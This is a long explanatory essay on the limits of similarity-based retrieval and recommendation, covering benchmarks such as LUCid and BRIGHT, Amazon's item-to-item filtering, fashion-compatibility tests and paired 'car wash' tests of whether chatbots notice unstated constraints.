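LUCid's own figure of 51.2% averages two very different groups. The figure is 22.1% for the hard subset, the 895 queries where the user's age, country or religion matters. This implies about 76% for the other 1,041 queries, where the needed conversations usually resemble the query.

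Retrieval was also much worse on the hard queries. In histories of 200 conversations, Contriever placed a needed conversation in its top ten for 34.5% of all queries but only 0.8% of the hard ones, which implies about 63% for the rest. Systems that first summarised the conversations into organised memories still found the right material in their top ten for only about 8% of the hard queries.

Picking ten of the 200 conversations at random would find a single needed one 5% of the time, so Contriever did worse than chance because of how the researchers built the test. For each hard query, they took a group of conversations that all revealed the necessary fact and kept only the one least similar to the query. They then filled the history with the conversations most similar to the query from a pool of about 700 irrelevant ones. A retriever that ranks by similarity is almost certain to put the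 needed conversation near the bottom.

Near-zero recall on the hard subset is therefore largely a result of how the subset was selected. It confirms that these retrievers rank by similarity and that a useful text can be very dissimilar to the query, but it doesn't measure how often people's queries depend on such texts. A real user might reveal their age in many conversations, and a retriever would find the one closest to the query more easily than the one LUCid kept. Okite and colleagues describe LUCid as a diagnostic test, not a measure of everyday performance.

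Stronger retrievers did only slightly better. E5-Mistral ranked the needed conversation in its top ten for 5.8% of the hard queries and in its top 50 for 32.7%, compared with 5% and 25% for random choice.

The tests of language models are more telling, because the selection should not mislead a model that judges usefulness directly. Okite and colleagues gave several models 30 conversations, including the needed ones, and asked them to rank the conversations by their importance for a personalised answer. On the hard subset, GPT-5.4-mini put the needed conversation in its top ten 8.2% of the time and Qwen-3.5-27B 12.9%, compared with 33% for guessing. When the researchers warned the models that an important conversation might be on an unrelated topic, GPT-5.4-mini rose to 12.3% and Qwen to 34.9%, which is still only about as good as guessing. Both are small models, and Qwen ran with its step-by-step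 reasoning turned off, so the best models of late 2026 may do much better.

Another test removed the ranking step. Four models each received a query and the user's messages from 50 past conversations. One of the four, Qwen, also judged whether each answer suited the user, and its judgments closely matched people's on a sample of 100 answers.

| What the model received | Suitable answers |
|---|---|
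| The query alone | 43–47% |
| The query and all 50 conversations | 49–57% |
| The query and only the needed conversations | 71–80% |
| The query and the fact itself | 95–96% |

Generic advice was often suitable by luck, particularly on health, where cautious answers fit most people. The models could nearly always use the fact when someone stated it, and could often infer it from the relevant conversation, but they rarely used it when the other conversations were also present.

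### Stronger encoders and training for reasoning

Some evidence suggests that retrieval errors come more from particular retrievers than from embeddings in general. *What the Query Remembers* (Zouak, Mani and colleagues, 2026) compared BM25 with nine dense encoders, the models that produce the embeddings, on searches for classical Arabic poems. Poetry is a hard case because a verse's wording is often a poor guide to its meaning.

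When queries described a poem's content in the searcher's own words, the best encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, found the right poem in its top five 74.8% of the time, compared with 39.2% for BM25. BM25 was slightly ahead when people wrote queries as if they half-remembered the poem. Adding half a verse from the poem to some of these queries raised BM25's success rate by 37.8 points and Qwen's by 12.8 to 23.2 points, depending on the verse. Rewriting the quoted words in other queries lowered BM25's success rate from 100% to 64.6% and Qwen's from 86.1% to 67.1%.

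Because the edits kept the target poem the same, they show that the strongest encoder relies on exact wording, though less than BM25 does. Another encoder, gte, lost even more performance than BM25 when the edits removed the quoted words.

In a further test, the researchers replaced the verses with plain explanations of their meaning and checked whether each encoder's results improved more when the explanation shared more words with the query. This link tended to be weaker in encoders that were better at finding poems (correlation −0.73). The result is consistent with stronger encoders depending less on word overlap, but it comes from only nine encoders and held only for the collection with descriptive queries.

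Training on harder pairs can also help. BRIGHT is a set of 1,384 real queries in subjects such as economics, psychology, mathematics and coding. Finding the right document may require working out what a program does or which theorem a problem needs, as *QReason* (2026) explains. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes how annotators built the part drawn from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They treated pages linked in good answers as relevant, and used Google to find pages on the same topic that didn't help answer the question. The topic alone therefore cannot identify the right page. A link in an answer is also better evidence that a page is useful than similar wording is, although some passages on a linked page may not be useful.

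The usual score is nDCG@10, which is higher when a system places relevant documents near the top of its first ten results. If a query has one relevant document, the score is 1/log₂(rank + 1) when that document is in the top ten and 0 otherwise. A document ranked first therefore scores 1, and one ranked third scores 0.5. Papers on BRIGHT report the average across queries, multiplied by 100.

*BRIGHT* (2024) introduced the test and reported a score of 24.3 for the best retriever. *ReasonIR* (2025) attributes the low scores partly to training data that pairs short factual queries with documents that answer them directly. It reports 29.9 for a retriever trained on a mixture of public data and artificial examples designed for reasoning. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) reports only 24.4 for the same retriever on the original queries, compared with 14.5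 for BM25 and 28.9 for a later retriever, DIVER. Query rewriting may explain the difference between ReasonIR's two scores, since the retriever does better when a language model rewrites queries to be longer.

Later systems scored much higher. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) reports 37.1 for another retriever that uses one embedding per document, and 63.4 for INF-X-Retriever, which also adjusts the query before searching. The set-ups differ, so the exact differences between scores mean little, but the increase shows that embedding-based retrieval can do better than the low scores of 2024.

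Training a retriever for reasoning doesn't remove the simpler biases, however. ReasonIR had the best score on Fayyaz's combined test, 8.0%, but it still chose the misleading document 92% of the time.

Some documents are still much harder to find than to recognise. *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026) collects queries about features that a document shows without stating, such as an implied opinion or a method of reasoning. Existing retrievers did very poorly on these queries, although language models could tell whether a document fitted when they were shown it. This resembles the experiments in which people recalled stories by surface similarity but recognised the better analogy when they saw both.

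The *OBLIQ-Bench* result seems to conflict with LUCid, where language models did badly even when given the conversation they needed. This may be because *OBLIQ-Bench* queries specify what to look for, such as a certain stance, whereas in LUCid the model must first infer that the answer depends on the user's age or country.

*OBLIQ-IR* (2026) narrows the gap by changing what counts as a match. Its retriever was trained in part to choose the same neighbours as a model that groups texts by author, which made its embeddings reflect style more and topic less. The retriever has 3 billion parameters, which is small for 2026, but it beat a search agent built on GPT-5.2 on every task reported. Its scores were still low, between 0.17 and 0.28 out of 1.

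### Language models as judges of relevance

If language models can recognise relevant documents, they could replace embedding distance. In *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, Benescu and de Jong (2026) had language models rate passages for web queries from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Judged against human ratings, the language models' rankings were no better than those from embeddings.

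To find out why, Benescu and de Jong examined 94 passages that people had rated irrelevant but GPT-5.1, with step-by-step reasoning turned on, had given the top rating. They concluded that the people were wrong about 89 of them. One query asks how a McDouble differs from a double cheeseburger, and the passage explains that it has one slice of cheese instead of two. Another asks whether Charles de Gaulle airport is in the main part of Paris, and the passage places the airport 25 km north-east of the city. Both passages seem to answer their queries, though neither repeats much of the query's wording.

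The figure of 89 is probably too high. One passage that the two researchers counted as a good answer about the life cycle of fleas describes adults that lay eggs in moist soil. Fleas lay their eggs on the animals they live on, so the passage is probably about another insect. The researchers also made these judgments themselves, and they examined only one kind of disagreement, which leaves out cases where the model wrongly rejected a passage. Even so, the clear examples show that human labels can contain the same surface errors as embeddings, and a test that relies on such labels will penalise a system for getting the answer right.

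The computation required limits the use of language models as judges. A retriever computes each document's embedding once, while a language model has to read every document again for every query. Developers therefore usually let a retriever pick a few dozen candidates and have the language model reorder them. Reordering helps with documents that look relevant but aren't, but it cannot recover a useful document that the retriever left out, which is the error LUCid tests for.

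### How labels change the result

In company reports, laws and patents, several passages often state the same fact, and a test that accepts only one of them counts the others as errors. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) introduced a test that accepts all the equivalent passages. When questions required four separate facts, a strong retriever's top ten results contained all four for 66.4% of questions about Wikipedia articles, but for only 27.9% of those about patents, 8.5% about finance and 5.0% about law. Wrongly rejected duplicates cannot explain this drop, because the test accepts them. When most documents in a collection resemble each other, closeness to the query may do little to identify the right one.

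Computer code shows most clearly how much the choice of labels matters. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether retrievers could use a description of a software change to find the files that programmers had edited to make it. Besides the program's source files, a project has test files, which check that the program behaves as it should. On 472 carefully written problem descriptions, dense retrieval ranked a test file first 59% of the time, and BM25 did so 34% of the time.

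Dense retrieval leads BM25 on these descriptions by 0.034 in nDCG@10 if only source files count as relevant, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The lead grows to 0.165 if edited test files count too. Splitting files into short pieces for both methods, as earlier comparisons often did, also widens the lead because it suits embeddings but handicaps BM25. Letting BM25 search whole files cut the lead from 0.121 to 0.034.

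Word matching also makes surface errors. A programmer's title for one change to pandas, a Python library for data analysis, contained the words "DOC" and "docs". BM25, a word-matching method, ranked a file from the documentation folder first, while dense retrieval correctly chose the source file. When a language model described the same change in terms closer to the code, BM25 ranked the source file first and dense retrieval ranked it seventh.

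The missing words account for much of the difference between the methods. When a language model added names that were likely to appear in the code, BM25 gained 0.11 to 0.19 and overtook dense retrieval on the carefully written descriptions. Combining the two methods' rankings worked better than using either alone. The team also tried to predict which method would do better on a given query, but nothing they tried worked.

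A test file can be a reasonable first result, since it may describe the faulty behaviour in nearly the same words as the query. A programmer needs the source file to repair the fault, but the test may be more useful for learning how the program is supposed to behave.

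## Evidence from recommendation systems

Online shops relate products in two main ways. A description-based system compares information about the products themselves, such as their titles, categories and pictures. A behaviour-based system, usually called collaborative filtering, links products that the same people bought or viewed. Collaborative filtering has no information about shape, so a similar shape cannot lead it to match an umbrella with a walking stick, but popularity can distort its results.

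Linden, Smith and York (2003) describe the behaviour-based method Amazon used in *Amazon.com Recommendations*. Matching by description, by contrast, might recommend other crime dramas or other Marlon Brando films to a customer who bought the Godfather films. In their view, such suggestions tend to be either too general, such as best-selling dramas, or too narrow, such as every book by one author.

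### Item-to-item filtering

Amazon's method compares items rather than customers. Suppose that a shop has six customers and three products:

| Customer | Kettle | Teapot | Bin bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carla | Yes | – | Yes |
| Dev | – | – | Yes |
| Ella | – | – | Yes |
| Finn | – | – | Yes |

The method has two stages, and the shop can do the slow one in advance:

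1. Take one product, such as the kettle. Go through everyone who bought it, and record each other product they bought. Here the kettle shares two customers with the teapot and three with the bin bags.
2. Turn each count into a similarity score, and save the scores in a table.
3. Repeat for every product in the catalogue.
4. When a customer visits, look up the products most similar to each of their past purchases, combine the lists and suggest the strongest matches.

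A common score is the cosine. Each product becomes a list with one number per customer, 1 for a purchase and 0 for none, so the formula reduces to

cos = customers who bought both / √(customers who bought the first × customers who bought the second)

The kettle scores 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82, with the teapot and 3/√(3 × 6), or 0.71, with the bin bags. The lists are actual purchase records, so the arbitrary rescaling that Steck and colleagues found in learned embeddings does not affect these scores.

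### Correcting for popularity

Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm* explains that simple counting would make a few bestsellers, such as Harry Potter books and bin bags, the top suggestions for every customer on every purchase.

Amazon therefore compared the actual count with the count to expect if the two products had nothing to do with each other. All six customers bought bin bags, so three kettle buyers should include three bin-bag buyers, which is exactly what the table shows. Only two of the six bought a teapot, so three kettle buyers should include one teapot buyer, but they include two. The teapot is the only product with a link to the kettle beyond its general popularity. (A real shop would need far more than six customers to trust such a difference.)

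Amazon took years to notice that its expected counts were too low. People who buy a lot are more likely to have bought any given product, so the buyers of a kettle are, on average, heavier shoppers than other customers. They are also more likely to have bought everything else. Smith and Linden gave the corrected formula in *Two Decades of Recommender Systems at Amazon.com* (2017):

expected count = Σ [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

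The sum runs over everyone who bought the kettle, n is the number of other purchases that person made, and p is the share of all purchases that are bin bags.

Suppose p is 1%, and that half of a shop's customers make 5 other purchases and half make 100. A light shopper has a 4.9% chance of buying bin bags and a heavy shopper 63.4%, for an average of about 34%. If 90 of 100 kettle buyers are heavy shoppers, about 58 of them will buy bin bags even if kettles and bin bags are unrelated. The old method would have given an expected count of 34 and wrongly indicated a strong link. Smith told Amazon Science that the correction was "a large improvement to recommendations quality".

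Popularity can sometimes be a useful signal. When Amazon's researchers built a neural network to suggest films on Prime Video, its first version did worse than a list of the previous two weeks' most popular rentals. The network had learned people's general tastes, but viewers mostly wanted recent releases. After the team retrained it to predict what customers would watch in the next two weeks, it outperformed item-to-item filtering by a factor of two, measured by whether a customer watched at least one of the top six suggestions.

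### A second kettle

A customer shopping for a kettle wants to compare kettles, but after buying one they rarely need another, and a teapot is usually a better suggestion. Economists call two kettles substitutes, because one replaces the other, and a kettle and a teapot complements, because people use them together. A recommendation system with a single score for "related" cannot distinguish substitutes from complements, however accurate the score is.

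There are exceptions, since the customer may want a second kettle for the office, and a second pack of bin bags is a sensible suggestion once the first has run out.

In *Inferring Networks of Substitutable and Complementary Products*, McAuley, Pandey and Leskovec (2015) trained a system called Sceptre to predict substitutes and complements separately. They used Amazon data on about 9 million products and 144 million reviews, taking substitutes mainly from "also viewed" links and complements mainly from "also bought" links.

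Sceptre reads a product's reviews and estimates how much of the text is about each of a number of topics. For each pair of products, it multiplies their shares of each topic, then adds up the results using one set of weights for substitutes and another for complements. A positive total predicts a link. Suppose that there are two topics, boiling water and tea. One kettle's reviews are 90% about boiling water and 10% about tea, another kettle's are 80% and 20%, and a teapot's are 20% and 80%. The substitute score might be boiling + tea − 0.5, and the complement score 5 × tea − boiling:

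| Pair | Boiling | Tea | Substitute score | Complement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two kettles | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.24 | −0.62 |
| Kettle and teapot | 0.18 | 0.08 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

The system learns the topics and the weights together, so the topics it finds are ones that help predict links. It also learns to treat substitutes as wrong answers when predicting complements, and vice versa. A second step predicts the direction of each link from differences in topics, price, rating and brand. Direction matters because a battery is a good suggestion for someone buying a laptop, but a laptop is a poor suggestion for someone buying a battery.

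Sceptre classified 94.8% of test pairs correctly for substitutes and 90.2% for complements, averaged over product categories. Complements are harder because few can be identified from the category alone, whereas substitutes usually belong to the same category. For men's clothing, a simpler method that used only Amazon's category tree got 78.7% right for substitutes but only 61.1% for complements, barely better than the 57.7% from random guessing.

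The share of good suggestions could be much lower than these accuracies, because the test contained similar numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. In the clothing catalogue, only about 5 products in 100,000 had a recorded link to any given item. Out of those 100,000, a classifier that judged about 90% of each kind correctly would accept four or five linked products and about 10,000 unlinked ones. Ranking the candidates helps, since a shop shows only the top few. Sceptre's top suggestions matched the recorded links far more often than random ones did, but still only a few per cent of the time at most. A missing link is weak evidence that two products don't fit, though, because Amazon listed only about 30 substitutes for a pair of trousers that may have had thousands.

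People's judgments were more informative. McAuley and his co-authors asked people to choose between Amazon's and Sceptre's suggestions for 200 items of clothing. For substitutes, people preferred Amazon's "also viewed" lists. For complements, they overwhelmingly preferred Sceptre's suggestions to the "also bought" lists, although Sceptre had learned from those same lists. One likely reason is that people often buy several pairs of jeans at once, which puts substitutes among the "also bought" links, whereas Sceptre had learned to separate substitutes from complements.

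Shopping basket data can also separate complements from substitutes without any text. Tian, Lautz and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Complements and Substitutes from Sales Data*, compared supermarket purchases with a null model, which plays the same role as Amazon's expected count. They checked the resulting groups against the shop's own product categories and a large collection of recipes and flavour compounds. Recipes are a good check because they record which foods people use together, independently of what one shop's customers bought.

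### Clothes that go together

Clothes show more clearly why closeness is a poor model of compatibility. Vasileva, Plummer and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Type-Aware Embeddings for Fashion Compatibility*, point out that compatibility, unlike closeness, does not carry over from one pair to the next. If a pair of shoes matches a hat and the hat matches a blouse, an embedding that places matching items close together has to place the shoes fairly close to the blouse, even if they clash. It also has to place all the shoes that match a given top close to each other, even if they look nothing alike.

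They solve this by measuring distance differently for each pair of types. To compare a top with a pair of shoes, the model multiplies both embeddings by a set of weights specific to tops and shoes, then measures the distance between the results. Suppose the first number in an embedding stands for colour and the second for shape, and a top is (2, 1), a pair of boots is (2, 9) and a pair of sandals is (2, 4). If the weights for tops and shoes are (1, 0), only colour counts, and both pairs of shoes match the top perfectly. In the general embedding, the boots and the sandals are still far apart.

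The standard test comes from Han, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Fashion Compatibility with Bidirectional LSTMs*. They collected 21,889 outfits that users had put together on the website Polyvore, and turned some of them into fill-in-the-blank questions. Each question has an outfit with one item removed and four candidates to fill the gap: the original item and three random items from other outfits, so guessing would get 25% right.

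A model that scored candidates by their similarity to each item in the outfit got 52.0%. It sometimes made the mistake of choosing a well-matched item of a kind the outfit already had. Han's model, which processes an outfit in order from tops to accessories and predicts the next item, got 68.6%.

Random wrong answers can make the test too easy. If the missing item is a pair of shoes and one candidate is an earring, the model can reject the earring without knowing anything about style. Vasileva and colleagues therefore took all the wrong answers from the same category as the right one. They also collected a larger set of outfits:

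| Model | Original outfits, random wrong answers | Original outfits, same category | Larger set, same category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise likeness, as rebuilt by Vasileva's team | 54.2% | 54.4% | 52.9% |
| Han's full model | 68.6% | 64.9% | 39.7% |
| Vasileva's model (small version) | 86.1% | 61.0% | 55.3% |

Vasileva's model lost 25 points when the easy wrong answers were removed, so recognising the missing category accounted for much of its original score. Han's model lost only about 4 points from that change but did much worse on the larger set of outfits. On that larger set, a larger version of Vasileva's model reached 56.2%, only about 3 points higher than choosing by similarity alone.

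Surface similarity works well partly because it is relevant to the task. According to *Learning Similarity Conditions Without Explicit Supervision* (2019), colour usually has the most influence on which items a learned model treats as compatible. Colour is easy to detect, but people also care about it when they get dressed, so matching by colour is not necessarily a surface error. Vasileva's team found that shape mattered more for scarves and jewellery.

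The test also exaggerates errors because it counts only the original item as correct. *Learning Fashion Compatibility from In-the-wild Images* (Popli, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows questions where more than one candidate seems right. A score of 56% therefore does not mean that 44% of the choices would look wrong to a person.

### Recommenders built on language models

Newer systems use a language model to describe the missing item before they search for it. *TATTOO* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o pictures of a partial outfit. The model identified each item's role, considered the outfit's colour, style, occasion, season, material and balance, and described a suitable addition. An embedding search then found the item closest to that description. *Autonomous Fashion Outfit Composition via Unified Aesthetic Foresight Model* (2026) uses a similar set-up with a Gemini model as a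 baseline.

This division of labour makes sense because embeddings are poor at identifying what completes an outfit but reasonably good at finding something that looks like "a black wool skirt". The language model therefore describes an item that would fit, and the embeddings find products similar to that description.

TATTOO was not trained on outfits, but it scored 65.7% on the stricter of two Polyvore tests, where no item appears in both the training and test outfits. The best trained model in the comparison scored 59.5%. On the other test, that model scored slightly higher than TATTOO, 67.1% to 66.0%.

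Explicitly prompting language models to identify what each item is for mattered most for weaker models. When the researchers removed that step, GPT-4o's score on a separate test of popular taste fell only from 79% to 78%, but the score of the weaker model, Llama 4 Maverick, fell from 75% to 53%.

Wording also affects the choice. In a preliminary experiment by Wu and colleagues, a conventional trained model scored 62.4% on the fill-in-the-blank test using pictures alone. Its score rose to 67.4% with the sellers' descriptions, and to 71.2% when the colour and material were added to each description. Relying on simple features helped in this case, but a vague or exaggerated description could presumably mislead the model.

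TATTOO did worse when it had to search a whole collection. It ranked the original item in its top ten 5.4% of the time, compared with 9.6% for the best trained model. Wu and colleagues blame the scoring, which accepts only one answer, and show results counted as failures that look like good matches, including a skirt nearly identical to the correct one. The examples are convincing, but the researchers chose them, and the trained models were scored the same way. Wu's team suggests that those models may have memorised some of the accepted answers.

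Purchase and preference records also remain useful. *CFALR* (2026) combines a language model with collaborative filtering to choose clothes for particular people. In its comparison, older collaborative filtering methods were still competitive, especially on Polyvore, possibly because that dataset records more choices per user. Such records can show that a customer never wears scarves, while a language model without them might recommend a scarf because it suits the customer's coat.

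None of these scores measures how customers would respond. In a fill-in-the-blank test, a system scores well by picking the item missing from somebody else's outfit. A live test would compare what shoppers buy, keep or return when they see different suggestions.

### Asking people whether suggestions are related

The most direct evidence on conceptual fit comes from asking users. In *Judging Similarity*, Yao and Harper (2018) did this on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, starting from 100 films. They built six algorithms, some based on the films' content and others on users' ratings or clicks, and collected more than 22,000 judgments of the results. They also surveyed more than 700 people about what they expected from such suggestions.

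The content-based algorithms matched people's expectations better, both for similarity and for the quality of the suggestions. Linden had a low opinion of matching by description, but was assessing something different. A shop wants its customers to discover something they will buy, whereas a person looking at "similar films" on a film's page expects films of the same kind. Two films may share an audience only because both were popular in the same year. One would then be a reasonable prediction for a fan of the other, but would look odd in a list of similar films.

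*A Field Study of Related Video Recommendations* (Zhong, Menezes and colleagues, 2018) compared several ways of recommending related film trailers to real users. Lists of the most similar films and lists of the newest films drew the most clicks, and people engaged most with the trailers when shown the newest films. A new film can attract a click without having much to do with the one on the page, so a high click rate is not evidence that people see a connection.

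Computed scores can sometimes stand in for human ratings. Jesse, Bauer and Jannach (2023), in *Intra-list similarity and human diversity perceptions of recommendations*, studied a common measure of how alike the items in a list are. The measure could predict well how varied people found the list, depending on how it was calculated. The researchers advise checking it separately for each application.

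### The Amazon chemicals case

In September 2017, Channel 4 News in Britain reported that Amazon's "frequently bought together" feature was suggesting combinations of chemicals that could be used to make explosives. The label made it look as though bomb-makers were shopping on Amazon and the company was helping them. Amazon replied that all its products complied with British law and that it was reviewing how its website presented them.

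The software developer Maciej Cegłowski disputed the report in his essay *Anatomy of a Moral Panic*. He argued that the pairings reflected lawful hobbies, such as amateur chemistry and home-made fireworks. For example, one item that the report treated as possible shrapnel is also commonly used to grind powders.

Cegłowski's explanation is more plausible, because a pairing normally needs a fair number of buyers and there are far more hobbyists than bomb-makers. But neither side had Amazon's purchase records, so neither could show who the buyers were. An innocent explanation also doesn't settle whether Amazon should display the suggestion, since a rare dangerous customer could use it too. Still, the products did go together, for a purpose the journalists had apparently not considered.

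### How common the errors are

Stories like this spread because they are striking, so they are very weak evidence of how often absurd suggestions occur. If a shop displays 100 million suggestions a day and one in a million is absurd, it still shows 100 absurd suggestions a day, enough for a steady supply of screenshots. The public might see much the same screenshots if one in a hundred were absurd.

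The shop's records solve part of this problem because they include the suggestions that nobody complained about. They can show how often people clicked on a suggestion or bought the product, but not why. A customer who ignores a teapot may find it irrelevant or may already own one. A customer who buys a second kettle may have received a useful reminder or may be replacing a faulty one. The records also contain few responses to products that the system never suggested, so they are weak evidence of what it should have suggested instead.

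To estimate the error rate, researchers would need to randomly sample the suggestions customers saw and ask those customers what they were trying to do. Yao and Harper's ratings come fairly close to this for films, but their sample started from 100 chosen films rather than from ordinary visits to the site. A shop could do this on its own pages by asking a small random share of customers whether a suggestion made sense and what they wanted it for.

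## Paired tests of practical advice and agents' choices

### The car wash question

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, saying they wanted to wash their car. All four recommended walking. But the car has to be there to be washed, so the right answer is to drive. A short distance is a good reason to walk for most errands, but here it conflicts with a requirement that the question doesn't state.

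Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes a larger trial by Opper, which sells access to AI models. Each model had to choose between walking and driving and give a reason. On a single attempt, 42 of the 53 chose walking. When Opper asked each model ten more times, five chose driving every time and 33 never did.

A model could make the correct choice for the wrong reason. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, correctly chose driving on the first attempt, but because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. It repeated this argument in all ten later attempts but concluded each time that walking was better.

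Opper's counts give an old or little-used model the same weight as one with millions of users, so they don't show how often people received the wrong advice.

Opper also had the survey platform Rapidata put the question to about 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving. Commenters on Hacker News (2026), a technology forum, doubted this result. Some participants may have tapped a button without reading the question. But if everyone who read it chose driving and everyone else chose at random, then 57% of participants did not read it, which seems too many. Carelessness probably explains only some of the wrong answers.

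According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, defenders of the models blamed the question for not specifying where the car is, since the owner might already have left it at the car wash. A chatbot could ask, but two IBM scientists interviewed for the article thought people would soon tire of one that kept asking what they meant.

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) partly tests this objection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended driving in none of 20 attempts when given only the question. When the prompt added that the user was at home and the car was in the driveway, the model recommended driving in 6 of 20. Ambiguity therefore explains only some of this model's errors.

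### Selectivity

A model that recommends driving for every errand would pass the car wash test. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, use pairs of questions to detect such a model. In one pair, the first person needs to get a car washed and the second needs to pick up a gift card from the car wash counter. Only the first needs to bring the car. Selectivity is how much more often a model chooses the more demanding action, here driving, when the constraint holds than when it doesn't:

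S = P(chosen when the constraint holds) − P(chosen when it does not)

A model that always recommends driving scores 1 − 1 = 0. One that always recommends walking also scores 0, as does one that picks at random. A perfect model scores 1.

The gift card pair comes from the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), the team's first set of questions. It is not a true minimal pair, because the second version also adds a friend's birthday and leaves out a road trip. In a sample of 100 HOB pairs, the two versions differed in length by ten words on average. The researchers therefore built CORE-100 for the revised version of their paper. In each of its 100 pairs, only one fact changes and the lengths differ by at most two words.

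Five human raters answered each version of every pair, and no rater saw both versions of a pair in the same round. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five raters preferred the intended action in each version and two other people agreed that only the intended fact had changed. They excluded 24 of the 141 candidates, including one that relied on the debatable assumption that household bleach is unsuitable for swimming pools.

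Ten models answered each version seven times in July 2026. GPT-5.4 chose the demanding action 91.6% of the time when the constraint held and 30.6% of the time when it did not, so its selectivity was 0.916 − 0.306 = 0.61. The table compares it with four of the other models and with people:

| | Demanding action chosen, constraint holds | Demanding action chosen, constraint absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
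| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 24.9% | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.87 |

Nine of the ten models were less selective than the raters. All ten over-applied constraints. When nothing required the demanding action, they chose it more often than people did.

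The human figures include ratings of confusing pairs that the researchers later dropped or rewrote. The raters would score higher on the final 100 pairs alone, but that comparison would be biased in their favor, because the researchers used the raters' agreement to choose which pairs to keep.

GPT-5.4's most frequent answers were right for both versions in 63 pairs. In 29 pairs it chose the demanding action both times, and in 8 it chose the easy one both times. A test made up only of questions like the car wash question would have missed the 29 failures and ranked GPT-5.4 above Qwen3-32B, which was more selective.

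### Objects that have to be present

HOB sorts hidden constraints into five types. Fourteen models answered its questions ten times each, with these average results when the constraint held:

| What the model has to notice | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| An object has to be present | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| A step or opening time matters | The shop has already closed | 81.7% |
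| The business doesn't offer the service | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| The method can't do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Something makes the plan invalid | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3% |

CORE-100 shows the same weakness. When the constraint held, the models chose the right action 73% of the time on questions where an object had to be present, and between 92% and 100% of the time on the other types. GPT-5.4 got 47% of the presence questions right, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got them all right. One question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. The models missed presence constraints more often than other constraints, but over-applied them about as often.

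In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) found a similar weakness using five questions about unstated physical constraints, such as whether to walk or sail to a dock to get a boat repaired. Eight models averaged 40%. Reasoning at length before answering raised a model's score on the full 100-question benchmark by only about three points. Five questions are too few for a precise figure, and without paired versions the test cannot detect over-application.

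It is unclear why presence is harder than the other types. One guess is that people often write that a sofa is too heavy to carry, but rarely need to write that a car has to be at the car wash.

### How distance and purpose combine

Li and colleagues also varied the distance in the car wash question from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and measured how likely each answer was:

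s = log P("walk") − log P("drive")

A positive score means the model favours walking. A model that understood the car wash question would favour driving at every distance. For comparison, they asked the same question about a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

The car wash and coffee shop curves had similar shapes. At 10 metres from the car wash, Qwen3-32B scored 4.9, meaning "walk" was e^4.9, or about 134, times as likely as "drive". It first favoured driving at 2 kilometres. For the coffee shop, it scored 8.4 at 10 metres and first favoured driving at 5 kilometres. The model was somewhat more likely to recommend driving when the errand was a car wash, but its answer still depended on the distance. Trips to a petrol station and a tyre shop gave similar results. Across the seven models and three errands, the correlation with the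 coffee shop curve was at least 0.80.

In the distance experiment, which gave the models no chance to write out any reasoning before they answered, GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that favoured driving to the car wash at 10 metres. In Opper's trial, which asked for a reason as well as a choice, it chose driving in only one of ten attempts. Results for a single question can evidently depend a lot on how the tester asks it.

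The first version of the paper reported that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal. That range came from one way of altering the text, which replaced the phrase about 100 metres with one about 100 kilometres, and the car wash with buying a coffee. Multiplying the distance by a thousand is a drastic change, so its large effect on the answer is unsurprising.

The ratio for the same six models ranged from 1.2 to 18.7 with vaguer replacements, such as "not far from my home" for the distance and "take care of something" for the goal. Qwen3.5-27B's ratio fell from 9.2 to 1.2. In the revised version, Li and colleagues treat the ratio only as a rough ranking.

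### Prompts that seem to help

Some prompts greatly improve answers to the car wash question. When Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work through four headings (situation, task, action and result), the number of correct answers out of 20 rose from 0 to 17. The model's description of the task was mainly about the car in all 17 correct answers and about the person in the three failures.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, then tried the same headings inside a commercial interview coach's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long. With the headings alone, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts. Given the long prompt, it answered correctly in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. The long prompt also told the model to lead with specifics. In one case, the model recommended walking before it worked through the headings,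 where it correctly noted that the car had to be there.

Neither study included an errand for which walking was right, so the prompts may simply have made the model readier to recommend driving.

Li and colleagues checked for this by trying three kinds of prompt on four models with the CORE-100 pairs. The prompts told the model to think step by step, to list the conditions the goal required, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model gave an improvement that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In that combination, breaking the goal into steps raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041. Six of the 12 estimated effects were negative.

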